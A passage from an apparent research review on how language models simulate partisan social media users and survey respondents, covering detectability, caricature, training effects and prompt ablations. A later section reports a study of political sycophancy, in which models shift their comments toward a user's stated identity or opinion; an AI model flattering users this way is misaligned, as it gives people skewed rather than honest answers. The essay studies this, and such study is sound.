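| Platform | Persona only | Best set-up, selected for meaning | Best set-up, selected to pass as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
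| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Selecting candidates to pass as human typically lowered detection by another 5 to 10 points, but it always stayed above chance. Selecting this way and selecting for meaning produced the same candidate only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. Selecting for meaning requires the real reply, so it can show what a model is able to produce but can't be used to simulate a new post.

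Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and preserving a person's meaning are competing goals. That may be too strong. A person could answer the same tweet in many ways, and the researchers did not measure how similar two replies by one person would be. If that similarity were 0.3, a score of 0.25 would be quite good.

A description can still change the content of a reply without correcting its form. Schwager and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between real replies and those of Llama-3.1-8B, with lower scores indicating a closer match. The distance was 0.615 with no information about the user, 0.513 with a biography and 0.428 with a posting history. The biography produced more than half of the improvement that the history did, even though it made the replies longer still. Some of the history's advantage may itself come from getting the length right. After fine-tuning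 on other people's replies, the model reached 0.418 with no information about the user, so much of the original gap evidently came from failing to match the general form of replies on X.

Fine-tuning that improved the form of replies did not always improve their content. In Luxembourgish, it brought the replies of all three models that Schwager and colleagues tested close to the right length, but moved them further from the real replies in meaning.

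The same research group compared prompting with fine-tuning on political discussions in German and English. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B three of a user's earlier exchanges and told it to keep to that user's style and perspective. They collected 1,000 replies per language from this model and another 1,000 from a version fine-tuned on 5,000 examples.

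The prompted replies contained more positive emotion than the real ones, and their use of conjunctions suggested more complex sentences. A classifier that sorted replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned was best at identifying the prompted ones, with an F1 of 0.83 in German and 0.80 in English, compared with 0.69 and 0.64 for the fine-tuned ones. Three examples were evidently not enough to remove the model's default cheerful tone. Münker and colleagues tested no condition without a posting history, so it is unclear how much of that tone the examples removed.

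### Safety training

One reply to this evidence is that the training that makes chat models safe and helpful also produces the default tone, and that a model without this training would write more like people. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) supports the first claim. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster for the American people, and completed a sentence on abortion access by calling it a right. The tuned model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion question.

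Tam also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. One direction in them separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Across the 84 prompts, values along this direction had a range of 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the tuned one. The tuned model still had the direction, and amplifying it in earlier experiments made the model's text more partisan, although sometimes for the wrong side. The two ranges are only roughly comparable, because Tam found the direction in the tuned model and it may not measure partisanship in the base model.

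Tam's results are good evidence that tuning suppresses partisan writing without erasing what the model learned about it. But the prompts named no speaker, so the results show where a neutral default comes from but not how well it persists when a prompt assigns a persona.

Base models from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families were the hardest to detect in Pagan and colleagues' study, but a classifier could still detect them. In He and colleagues' test, nearly all the base models also missed the emotions of both sides, and almost none wrote differently for liberals and conservatives. He and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not have suited base models. If the prompts were not the problem, the training that makes a model mild also makes it respond to a political label, so removing that training would remove both effects.

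### Small and old models

GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo are obsolete, and most of the other models in these studies are small, but size alone does not seem to be the problem. The 70-billion-parameter Llama in Pagan and colleagues' study was no harder to detect than the smaller models. In He and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 was the model that aligned least with either side, even when the prompt named one.

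In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models to simulate Reddit users and people chatting with an AI assistant. The models received a user's history and a persona summarising it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which of two replies the real user had written. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B did little better than Qwen3-8B, which is about one-fiftieth the size of the larger Qwen. Their replies tended to be wordy and hedged, like an assistant's.

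Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B further, rewarding replies that a judge found hard to distinguish from the real user's. Human judges preferred the resulting replies to the real ones 50 per cent of the time on Reddit and 57 per cent in the chats. A rate of 50 per cent means that they could not tell the two apart. With the right training, a small model can therefore write convincingly in other people's styles. The Reddit test used one forum for embarrassing personal stories and one for world news, so it provides little evidence about partisan anger. The judges also found the Reddit threads hard to assess.

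### Stronger prompts

The complaint about weak prompts is the most convincing of the three. He and colleagues told the model only which political side to take, and Nudo and colleagues also found that a political label alone had little effect on replies. Cirulli and colleagues represented a hostile user with a single comment. Posting histories and retrieved posts worked better than descriptions wherever researchers compared them. None of these studies asked for a particular emotion, such as a furious post against mask mandates. Political cues may have left the tone unchanged because they didn't specify one.

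In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat stance and emotion separately, since two people can oppose the same policy, one with outrage and the other with worry. They trained Qwen3-8B to work out a user's stance, emotion, beliefs, goals, values and communication style before writing a reply. A language model then judged how well each reply matched the main points and attitudes of the user's real reply. With prompting alone, Qwen3-8B averaged about 10 out of 100 across six datasets. On comments about political blog posts, their training method scored 12.6 and the best alternative 10.9. Separating emotion from stance helped, but matching a particular person's reaction remained very difficult.

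### Models from late 2026

Current models still have recognisable styles. In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories for *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from the other eight laboratories, the identifying models were right at most 35 per cent of the time. For example, they usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's.

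The result shows that newer models still have default styles, but it doesn't establish that those styles persist when a model is given a political persona. The texts weren't social media posts by simulated partisans, and a 40-word post contains far fewer clues than an article. A post could also express the right amount of anger and still have a laboratory's recognizable style. Settling the question for current models would require repeating He and colleagues' comparison, scoring stance and emotion separately and including posting histories and direct requests for anger among the prompts.

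## The case that political cues produce caricature

Giving a model a user's real posts brings its replies closer to that person's in length and meaning. According to Nudo and colleagues, it also turns the person into a caricature, with group traits that are stronger or more frequent than in real life. They call a model's systematic amplification of a user's most noticeable traits "generative exaggeration."

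### The same tweets, answered twice

Nudo and colleagues chose their 1,186 users from 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 US election, and had each model reply to the same tweets those users had replied to. The six models were a larger and a smaller one from each of three families: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 from Google, two Mistral models with 123 billion and 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V3 and V2.

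The prompt with the numeric leaning label included a short explanation of the scale. The prompt with the posting history told the model to take its tone and priorities from the user's biography and did not state the user's leaning. Both prompts included the conversation so far and asked for a reply of at most 100 characters.

In one thread, someone scolded voters who refused to support Biden. The real user replied that a vote for Biden would make people lose their rights. Gemma 3, given that user's history, began its reply with "Exactly!" and called "Sleepy Joe" a menace. The reply matched the user's opposition to Biden, but it added a nickname and agreed with the tweet it was supposed to contradict.

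With only the label, about 45 per cent of DeepSeek V3's replies for Republican users supported the Republican side. With histories, 95 per cent did. For neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 per cent. The totals for all users show how far this moved the whole set:

| Replies | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3, leaning label | 15% | 54% | 31% |
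| DeepSeek V3, posting history | 63% | 8% | 29% |

The label produced totals much closer to the real ones, even though more than half of the replies for Republican users did not support their side. A researcher who checked only the totals would choose the prompt that represented individual partisans less accurately.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception. Even when it had users' posting histories, 36 per cent of its replies were neutral, and Nudo and colleagues found that it reproduced users' politics better than the other models did. Posting histories therefore don't always turn nearly every reply into a declaration of support.

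### When a higher consistency score is worse

Nudo and colleagues summarise these results with a measure of ideological consistency:

consistency = 1 − average of |C − s| / 2

Here C is the user's side (−1 for Democratic, 0 for neutral, +1 for Republican) and s is the score of each reply on the same scale. Suppose a Republican user's four replies score +1, 0, +1 and −1. The values of |C − s| / 2 are 0, 0.5, 0 and 1. Subtracting their average, 0.375, from 1 gives the user a consistency of 0.625. A simulation that supports the Republicans in all four replies gets 1.0, which makes it more consistent than the person it imitates and therefore less realistic.

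The useful measure is the gap between the simulation's score and the real user's, but even that can hide differences in behavior. A Republican who takes no side three times and supports the party once also scores 0.625, despite behaving quite differently from the first. For neutral users, the score can't fall below 0.5, because no reply is more than one point from 0. A simulation that made a neutral user partisan in every reply would score 0.5, the same as one that made a Republican never mention a side.

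The classifier counts only explicit support, which could also inflate the gap between people and models. The meaning of a real reply often depends on the tweet above it. "Sure he will" may be plainly anti-Trump in its thread but count as neutral on its own. If models name the candidate more often than people do, part of their apparent partisanship comes from being more explicit.

### Insults, hashtags and emojis

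All six models produced few toxic replies when given only the label. With histories, toxic replies became more common, and both Google models exceeded the human rate of about 5 per cent. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reproduced users' politics better than any other model, even though the two Google models were the worst at matching users' level of toxicity. A model can therefore exaggerate one trait without exaggerating another.

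Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. A reply at least as toxic as 24 of the 30 would be at the 80th percentile. If a model drew evenly on a user's range, its replies would fall above and below the 50th percentile about equally often. Replies from nearly all the models tended to fall above it, and the Google models' replies clustered at the 100th percentile, at least as toxic as every tweet in the prompt. This is good evidence that the models don't sample evenly from a user's history, but weaker evidence that they exaggerate, because people may be ruder than usual when they answer a provocative political tweet. The rank of each user's real reply would be a better benchmark.

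The overuse of symbols is easier to see. These are the numbers per 100 replies, calculated from Nudo and colleagues' counts:

| Symbols per 100 replies | Real users | DeepSeek V3, leaning label | DeepSeek V3, posting history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags, pro-Democratic replies | 3 | 78 | 65 |
| Hashtags, pro-Republican replies | 4 | 70 | 54 |
| Emojis, pro-Democratic replies | 30 | 50 | 107 |
| Emojis, pro-Republican replies | 49 | 17 | 91 |

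The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek V3's pro-Democratic replies as in people's, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 were up to 10 to 15 times as common. Some hostile hashtags, including #oldmantrump, were slightly less common than in real replies. The individual ratios are unreliable because people used so few hashtags, but the overall excess is far too large to be due to chance.

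Generative exaggeration accounts fairly well for emojis, since the model used more of them when the prompt included a user's tweets, but it doesn't account for hashtags. DeepSeek V3 and both Google models used more hashtags when the prompt gave only a number and none of the user's tweets, so they can't have been amplifying a habit found in those tweets. A simpler explanation is that these models add hashtags to political tweets by default, and that real examples partly correct this.

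The models' lexical diversity was higher than people's in small samples and lower in large ones, and histories also brought it closer to people's. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model came closest. The same model once followed a remark about judges' duty to uphold the law with a long string of hearts, rockets and party poppers. Nudo and colleagues excluded replies of more than 280 characters from the vocabulary and symbol counts, so the figures omit some of the most absurd output.

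### Whether the right fares worse

Nudo and colleagues conclude that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but their counts give this little support. With histories, all six models wrote fewer pro-Republican replies than the real users did (774 to 1,130, against 1,234) and more than twice as many pro-Democratic ones (1,640 to 2,527, against 782). DeepSeek V3, with histories, also overused both hashtags and emojis more on the Democratic side.

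These counts group replies by the side each reply takes, not by the user's own side. The simulation could still distort individual Republicans more while turning many neutral users into Democrats. But anyone who wants to correct for a bias against the right would first need the figures broken down by user, since the most visible error in the totals is too many Democrats.

### What the two prompts can and can't separate

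Nudo and colleagues describe the change from label to history as an increase in context, and say that more context produces more exaggeration. But the prompts also differ in kind, since the label states a side as a number, while the history shows how a person writes and the model has to infer the side. DeepSeek V3 might have followed the history better because examples are easier to use than a number like −0.64. A cleaner test would add the history to the label, or vary the number of tweets from one to 30, and check whether the overshoot grew steadily.

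Neither condition measured the models' default tone, either, so the hashtags may have been there all along.

The histories contained only political tweets because the dataset covered the election, so someone who posts about Trump once a week and about fishing every day would appear to be interested only in politics. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that general histories might have led to different results, but argue that political posts suit a study of political replies. Adding non-political posts may not help much. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) ran simulations with survey-based personas and found that adding non-political details did not reduce polarisation, but removing explicitly partisan statements did.

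These objections apply more to the explanation than to the observation. Most of the models given 30 of a person's tweets took sides far more often than that person did, whatever the cause.

### Recognisable or exaggerated

A persona should change what a model writes, so a difference from the default does not prove caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measures caricature in two ways. Individuation is how easily a classifier can distinguish a persona's posts from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. Exaggeration is how far the posts reflect the persona's general characteristics instead of the topic.

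To measure exaggeration, they collect the words that distinguish what a persona writes when given no topic from what an unspecified person writes about the topic. For a conservative and the topic of personal care, the first set included "government", "traditional" and "responsibility", and the second included "skincare" and "products". Converting the words to lists of numbers gives a line from the topic to the persona, and any post can be scored by its similarity to that direction. The final measure is

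exaggeration = (persona on topic − person on topic) / (persona without topic − person on topic)

A result of 0 means that the persona's posts are as focused on the topic as an unspecified person's, and 1 means that they read as if the prompt had named no topic. Suppose an unspecified person's posts about rent caps score 0.1, a landlord's posts on no particular topic score 0.5, and the landlord's posts about rent caps score 0.2. The landlord's rent cap posts are 0.1 above the bottom of a range that is 0.4 wide, so the exaggeration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The exaggeration would be much higher for a post that was meant to be about moisturiser but is mostly about limited government.

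Cheng and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-4 in 2023. In simulated forum comments, exaggeration was greatest on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and lower on more specific ones. Political, racial and non-binary personas were among the most exaggerated. In a smaller test with tweets about public figures and social groups, the classifier identified the Democratic persona with 94 per cent accuracy and the Republican one with 88 per cent, but the Republican tweets were more exaggerated on average. The Democratic persona had relatively high exaggeration scores on topics related to race.

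This test has the opposite weakness to Nudo and colleagues' study. It separates persona from topic but compares GPT-4 only with itself. Some real partisans do bring the government into a conversation about skincare, and the formula would count a faithful imitation of them as exaggerated. The test is most useful as a warning sign that prompts a comparison with real posts. The effect of topic also suggests that Nudo and colleagues gave their models a comparatively easy task, since the models were answering particular tweets.

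### Simulated survey respondents

Surveys make it easier to compare models with people, because both answer the same question on the same scale. In a 2024 study that Michailidis and colleagues build on, Bisbee and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with personas that matched 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. The personas included age, race, income, party and ideology. The model rated parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

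Within each party, the simulated respondents were more partisan than the real ones, often by 10 to 20 points on questions about parties and ideological groups. The errors on the two sides largely cancelled out, so the overall averages resembled the human ones. The simulated answers also varied too little. A group can have the right average and still be a caricature if all its members give nearly the same answer.

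Together the two faults can badly mislead somebody planning a real survey. In 2012, American partisans rated their own side 47.4 points more warmly than the other. The sample needed to detect a later increase is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / increase)²

In the human data, the increase was 7.8 points and the standard deviation was 31.4, so the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the increase was 16.2. In the simulated data, the increase was 12.5 points and the standard deviation was 16.1, so the squared ratio was 1.7. The sample size needed to detect a change is proportional to this squared ratio. A researcher who relied on GPT-3.5 Turbo and wanted a 99 per cent chance of detecting the change would interview 33 people, about a tenth of the number needed based on the human data.

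The degree of exaggeration also varied over time. The same prompt gave less extreme ratings in July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model, than in April. A measurement of caricature therefore applies to one version of a model and may not hold after the next update.

Newer models' answers still vary too little. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas from 14,000 respondents in 28 European countries and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Among real people, the attributes in the persona accounted for 19 per cent of the variance in answers. Measured against the same human variance, the persona accounted for 62 per cent with Gemini and 47 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Both models' answers had a correlation below 0.3 with those of the individual behind the persona.

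Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The models relied most on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question, and repeating the question restored little of the missing variation. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating attitudes, ignoring networks*, found a similar pattern in simulated answers about misinformation. The answers were too predictable, and gave too much weight to a person's attitudes and too little to the people that person knew.

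Choosing a number is much simpler than writing a post, so none of this shows that GPT-5-mini would overuse #MAGA. But models overstate the link between a person's description and opinions even when there is no prose to classify, which makes it harder to dismiss Nudo and colleagues' result as a quirk of their classifier or of X.

### Why a model might exaggerate

People exaggerate groups too, and psychologists have an explanation. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group:

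representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

People tend to overestimate how common a trait is in a group when it is more common there than elsewhere. Only about 10 per cent of people of Irish descent have red hair, but it comes to mind because less than 2 per cent of the world's population has it. Suppose that 5 per cent of Marlow Bay's landlords post about property rights, compared with 0.5 per cent of its tenants, while 60 per cent of landlords and 50 per cent of tenants post about repairs. Landlords are then 10 times as likely as tenants to post about property rights, but only 1.2 times as likely to post about repairs. A caricatured landlord therefore talks about property rights, although real landlords post about repairs far more often.

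Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models make the same mistake. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to place the American parties on issues, and compared the answers with the views of each party's supporters. One of their measures, γ, comes from the equation

predicted position = own supporters' average + γ × (own average − other side's average)

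γ measures how far a prediction overshoots a party's actual average position, as a fraction of the distance between the two parties, so an exact prediction has a γ of 0. On health insurance, where 1 means a government plan and 7 means private insurance, Republicans averaged 4.9 and Democrats 3.1. Survey respondents placed the Republican Party at 5.1 (γ = 0.13), while GPT-3.5 placed it at 6.9 (γ = 1.11). Across ten issues, the average γ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models.

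A party's platform can be more extreme than its voters, so some of this overshoot may be correct. But the same applies to the human guessers, who overshot less. The size of the errors also fits the theory. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, but the answer most distinctive of Republicans was 6, and GPT-3.5 overshot the Republican average by 2.01 points. On a question where the most common and most distinctive answers were the same, it overshot by 0.89 points.

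Warning a model about stereotyping sometimes reduced it. One measure of stereotyping fell from 115 to 27 for GPT-4, close to the 18 calculated from real supporters' answers, but rose from 11 to 17 for Llama 3 8B. Jeoung and colleagues asked the models to describe parties, not to speak as their members, so the results show that models represent partisans in an exaggerated way, but not that this affects the tweets they simulate.

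Nudo and colleagues offer a different cause. They say that next-word training gives extra weight to slogans and labels because these predict the surrounding text so well. They did not test this, and the mathematics of next-word training points the other way. If #MAGA appears in a share p of some kind of reply and the model gives it probability q, the average training penalty is

−p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

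which is smallest when q equals p. With p at 0.04, the penalty is 0.17 for a model that also says 0.04, and 0.53 for one that says 0.4. On text like its training data, a model pays for overusing a slogan. A prompt that announces a Trump supporter might still resemble parody more than it resembles a real thread, and a well-trained model would then produce parody.

Comparisons of models before and after their later training suggest that much of the exaggeration arises during that training. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three open models answer questions on economics as Democrats, Republicans and members of four other groups. The versions with only pre-training shrank the differences between groups to about 70 per cent of their real size, while the chat versions roughly doubled them. In a much smaller check, Jeoung and colleagues found that Llama 2 exaggerated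 Republican positions less before its training on human feedback.

The doubling could occur even if the chat models' pictures of each group are no more extreme. Suppose one group splits 60 to 40 on a question and another splits 40 to 60, a distance of 20 percentage points. A model that always gives each group's majority answer would widen the distance to 100 points, even though it identifies both majority views correctly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this reading. When asked to produce answers in set proportions, chat versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models missed the target by more than their pre-trained versions did. In the OLMo-2 family, the error grew at every stage of training after pre-training.

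A model that always chose a user's majority stance could explain why a user who backs Trump in 60 per cent of posts does so in 95 per cent of simulated ones. But if most of a neutral user's tweets took no side, such a model would have made that user more neutral, whereas DeepSeek V3 made neutral users partisan. The representativeness account fits that result better, because it predicts that the model would overweight the few tweets that did take a side.

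Later training can strengthen the effects of some traits and weaken others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 57 personal attributes changed the answers of seven small models before and after this training. The average effect afterwards was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the model. In OLMo-3, the first stage of later training amplified most effects but weakened the effect of gender.

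## Which part of the prompt makes posts partisan

Nudo and colleagues have little evidence for their conclusion that prompt design does not drive generative exaggeration, which they attribute to training. They wrote only one prompt for each condition, and switching from one to the other greatly changed how often most of the models took sides. If deleting a few sentences from the prompt makes the same model less partisan, training can't be the whole explanation for caricature. The distortion appeared in several model families, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could be the prompts, since all six models received the same two.

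Testing the claim requires holding the model fixed and changing the description of the speaker one piece at a time.

### Deleting the partisan sentences

Michailidis and colleagues published an ablation of this kind in October 2026. They built personas from respondents' answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, including their age, income, religion, ideology and the problems they thought most important. Three kinds of sentence in the personas were openly partisan. One gave the person's party identity ("You are a strong Democrat"), another their past vote, and a third the parties, politicians and groups they loved or hated. Respondents had rated these from 0 to 100, and the personas listed those rated 90 or more as loved and those rated 10 or less as hated.

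The researchers first removed the lists from the personas, then party identity as well, and then the past vote. Even the least detailed persona still included the person's ideology, such as "slightly liberal", so none of the personas were apolitical.

Each simulated person began by answering a questionnaire alone. It asked for ratings of the two parties, whether their members were honest, selfish and so on, and whom the person would follow online. Then 500 simulated users spent 5,000 steps on an imitation of Twitter, and the researchers repeated this with 10 random seeds. At each step a user received ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. After a repost, the model was shown the author's short biography and follower count and chose whether to follow. The main results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

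| Removed from the persona | Gap in feeling between the parties | Trait judgements and follow choices | Ties between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points wider than in the survey | Almost wholly loyal to one's own side | Almost none |
| Love and hate lists | Matches the survey | No change | No change |
| Lists and party identity | Narrower than in the survey | Less one-sided | Largest increase, with Republicans near a real rate |
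| Lists, party identity and past vote | Narrower than in the survey | Less one-sided | Democrats near a real rate too |

The 15-point error may come partly from how the lists turn numbers into words. Suppose a respondent rated her own party 90 and the other party 10, a gap of 80. Her persona includes a statement that she loves one and hates the other, which a model could reasonably translate back into 100 and 0. That widens the gap by 20 points even if the model doesn't stereotype partisans as extreme. The persona of a respondent who gave 85 and 15 includes no statement about love or hate.

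Removing the lists corrected the average gap within each party, but not necessarily each person's. It also didn't change how the simulated users judged people. With the full persona, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican described Democrats the same way. These judgements softened only when party identity was also removed. The survey had no comparable questions, so the size of the error is unknown, but real partisans are unlikely to be unanimous.

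No version of the persona matched every benchmark. One benchmark was a Twitter network of American legislators, in which 21.5 per cent of ties crossed party lines. Michailidis and colleagues measure segregation with the E-I index,

E-I = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / all ties

which is −1 when nobody follows an opponent and 0 when half of all ties cross party lines. The legislators' network scores 0.215 − 0.785, or −0.57. The full personas produced an index close to −1. Simulated Democrats came near the legislators' rate only after all three kinds of sentence had gone, by which point the gap in feeling was too small.

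The questionnaire had a similar problem. Among the barest personas, 46.0 per cent of Democrats and 22.4 per cent of Republicans said they would follow a member of the other party. In a study of political Twitter users in 2012, 33 per cent of liberals followed conservatives and 20 per cent of conservatives followed liberals. The Republican figure is close to the conservative one, though the first measures intention and the second behaviour. The difference between the parties is also doubtful, since a later field experiment found that Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side about equally when forming ties.

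In a separate test, the researchers removed partisan sentences only from the public biographies that other simulated users could see, and the network changed very little. The segregation therefore came mostly from each user's private instructions.

The results were similar for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, although cost limited the GPT-5.4-mini runs to 200 personas and 2,000 steps. This is strong evidence that prompt design matters, but Michailidis and colleagues say that the model itself may also distort behaviour.

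The study also provides little evidence about the wording of posts. The researchers measured questionnaire answers, reposts and ties, and they scored a reposted author's partisanship from that person's survey ratings, not from the text. A simulated Democrat could refuse to follow any Republicans and still write comments in the polite default tone.

### Why a few sentences might weigh so much

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, meaning how much a trait stands out. Survey researchers ask everyone for a position on every question, including people who hardly care. A Marlow Bay landlord who thinks about the rent cap twice a year will still tick "oppose". Her answer becomes "You oppose the rent cap" in the persona, and the model is given that line every time it writes for her. The model then follows her survey answer as if it were an instruction. Adding "You never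 talk about politics" might not help, because that line also brings up politics.

Posting histories could create the same problem. Nudo and colleagues' histories were entirely political, so politics dominated the prompt, whereas the numeric label was a single mention of politics and had much less effect. On this account, the prompt and the model both contribute, because the prompt contains little except politics and the model treats everything in it as relevant.

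To test whether other interests would reduce political polarisation, Michailidis and colleagues told half of the simulated users that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. Political polarisation stayed the same. As the researchers deleted partisan sentences from the prompts, users divided more along soccer lines, though never as much as along political ones. This fits the idea that the remaining sentences gain influence when others are removed.

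A single sentence about soccer is a weak test because it appeared alongside several about politics. The personas included each respondent's political engagement, which is closely related to the salience hypothesis, but the researchers never varied it. Running the same personas with and without that information would show whether it makes the least interested personas less partisan.

Suchecki and Florès found that models rely most on the attribute closest in meaning to a question, which suggests a narrower explanation. It fits the table above rather well. The love and hate lists, which came from ratings of parties, affected ratings of parties, while party identity affected judgements about party members. If closeness in meaning matters most, a landlord's two flats should dominate her post about the rent cap, and her party should dominate her reply to a tweet about Trump. General salience would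 instead make her party prominent in both.

Their results also show why an ablation can mislead. When they withheld the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place on 13 of 15 questions. Partisan sentences overlap even more than most attributes do. Suppose a model supports the Democrats in 20 per cent of posts when the persona has no partisan sentence, and in 80 per cent when it includes a sentence that the person is a strong Democrat, a sentence that the person voted for Biden, or both. Deleting either sentence from the full persona leaves the figure at 80 per cent, so neither appears to matter, but deleting both lowers it by 60 points.

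Suchecki and Florès handle overlap with Shapley values, which average an attribute's effect over every possible order of adding the attributes. In the example, each sentence contributes 60 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 30. Overlap was only partial in their data. Withholding the three strongest attributes removed about half of the variation that the persona explained, and the remaining attributes compensated for only 14 to 19 per cent of the lost contribution.

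For the same reason, removing sentences cumulatively doesn't prove that party identity matters more than the love and hate lists. Party identity was removed second, after the lists, and removing it first might have had less effect.

### Identity and opinion

A description such as "strong Democrat" gives a model a person's political identity, from which it has to infer their opinion on a given policy. A sentence such as "I oppose the rent cap" states the opinion directly. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these cues in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, a study of models' tendency to adjust their answers to what a user seems to believe.

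Fu and colleagues wrote 450 policy dilemmas and paired each with a short news item that gave evidence for both sides. Thirteen models commented on the news under four conditions: with no information about the user, with the user's political identity, with the user's opinion, and with both. The identities came from nine groups in a Pew Research Center typology of Americans. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers measured how far each cue moved the score.

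The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion. The gap between the effects of right-leaning and left-leaning identities was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5, while opinions moved it 5.2 points in the wrong direction. Llama-3.3-70B moved 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two effects was −0.76, so a test that used only identity cues would rank the models in roughly the reverse order of a test that used only opinion cues.

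Adding the second cue had a limited effect. Together, the two cues produced an average shift of 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas their separate shifts added up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. When the cues conflicted, the identity cue sometimes had the stronger effect. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right when a user described as a committed conservative had just argued for the left-wing position.

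The identity descriptions also contained opinions, so the separation is incomplete. The one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" includes support for Trump, restrictive views on abortion and a preference for military strength over diplomacy. This makes it closer to one of Michailidis and colleagues' full personas than to a bare label. The judges also agreed less about comments that responded to both cues than about the others.

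These cues described the user the model was answering. In a second experiment, five of the models also received a persona to write as. That persona explained between 11 and 25 per cent of the variation in the comments' political position, more than any other cue for three of the five models. But it explained at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in how far the user's identity and opinion moved a comment. A persona apparently sets a starting position but has little effect on how much the model responds to the user. Most of the remaining variation came from differences between the news items, so the topic also mattered.

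### Choosing a side and defending it

A persona can determine which side a political post takes and supply the reasons for taking it. A stance instruction determines only the side, so it is useful for separating the two effects.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users argue with another model about the statements in the Political Compass Test. In Persona mode, the simulated user had a political orientation and took whichever side followed from it. In Argument mode, users of every orientation had to defend both sides, using three prepared arguments that suited their values. The researchers recorded how often the other model ended up accepting or extending the user's argument. Four models from the Qwen and Llama families played both the user and the other model.

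When the persona chose the side, the models were 36.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. When the side was fixed, the difference fell to 13.6 points. About 63 per cent of the gap disappeared once left-wing and right-wing users were defending the same positions. This figure is approximate because Argument mode also supplied the arguments, whereas users in Persona mode could invent their own.

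This outcome measures how another model reacts to a text, not how partisan the text is, so a check on the arguments themselves is more informative about posts. Human annotators who didn't know the assigned orientation or side read 100 arguments and correctly identified the orientation in 92 per cent and the side in 96 per cent. The persona was still visible when it no longer determined the side. For example, the radical left and radical right personas can both reject the claim that a company's only duty is to make profits for its shareholders. The radical left argument is about the exploitation of workers, and the radical right argument is about protecting national industry.

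Without the same figure for real people's arguments, 92 per cent could mean either that the model imitated political voices faithfully or that it wrote easily recognised stereotypes. The prompts encouraged recognisable arguments by listing typical concerns for each orientation, such as class struggle for the radical left.

A persona can also override a stance instruction. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write first-person narratives for people arguing against their usual side. In one, a member of the "Outsider Left" was supposed to make the right-wing case on parental leave, using the fact that 48 per cent of parents had arranged flexible hours or unpaid leave with their employers. The narrator cites this figure, but complains that the system is rigged and ends by calling for paid leave as a right. Elbouanani and colleagues warned GPT-5.6 Sol in their prompt not to switch sides just because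 a combination looked unusual. This may be why its arguments so rarely failed, though the difference in models may also have contributed.

If a prompt says to oppose the Marlow Bay rent cap, a left-wing persona might argue that the cap gives the council an excuse not to build homes, while a right-wing persona might object that it violates property rights. A classifier tied to parties would probably score both posts as neutral, and one for opinions on rents would score both as opposed. Neither score would show how the persona affected the post, so an ablation needs a separate measure of the reasons given.

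### When a model writes the persona

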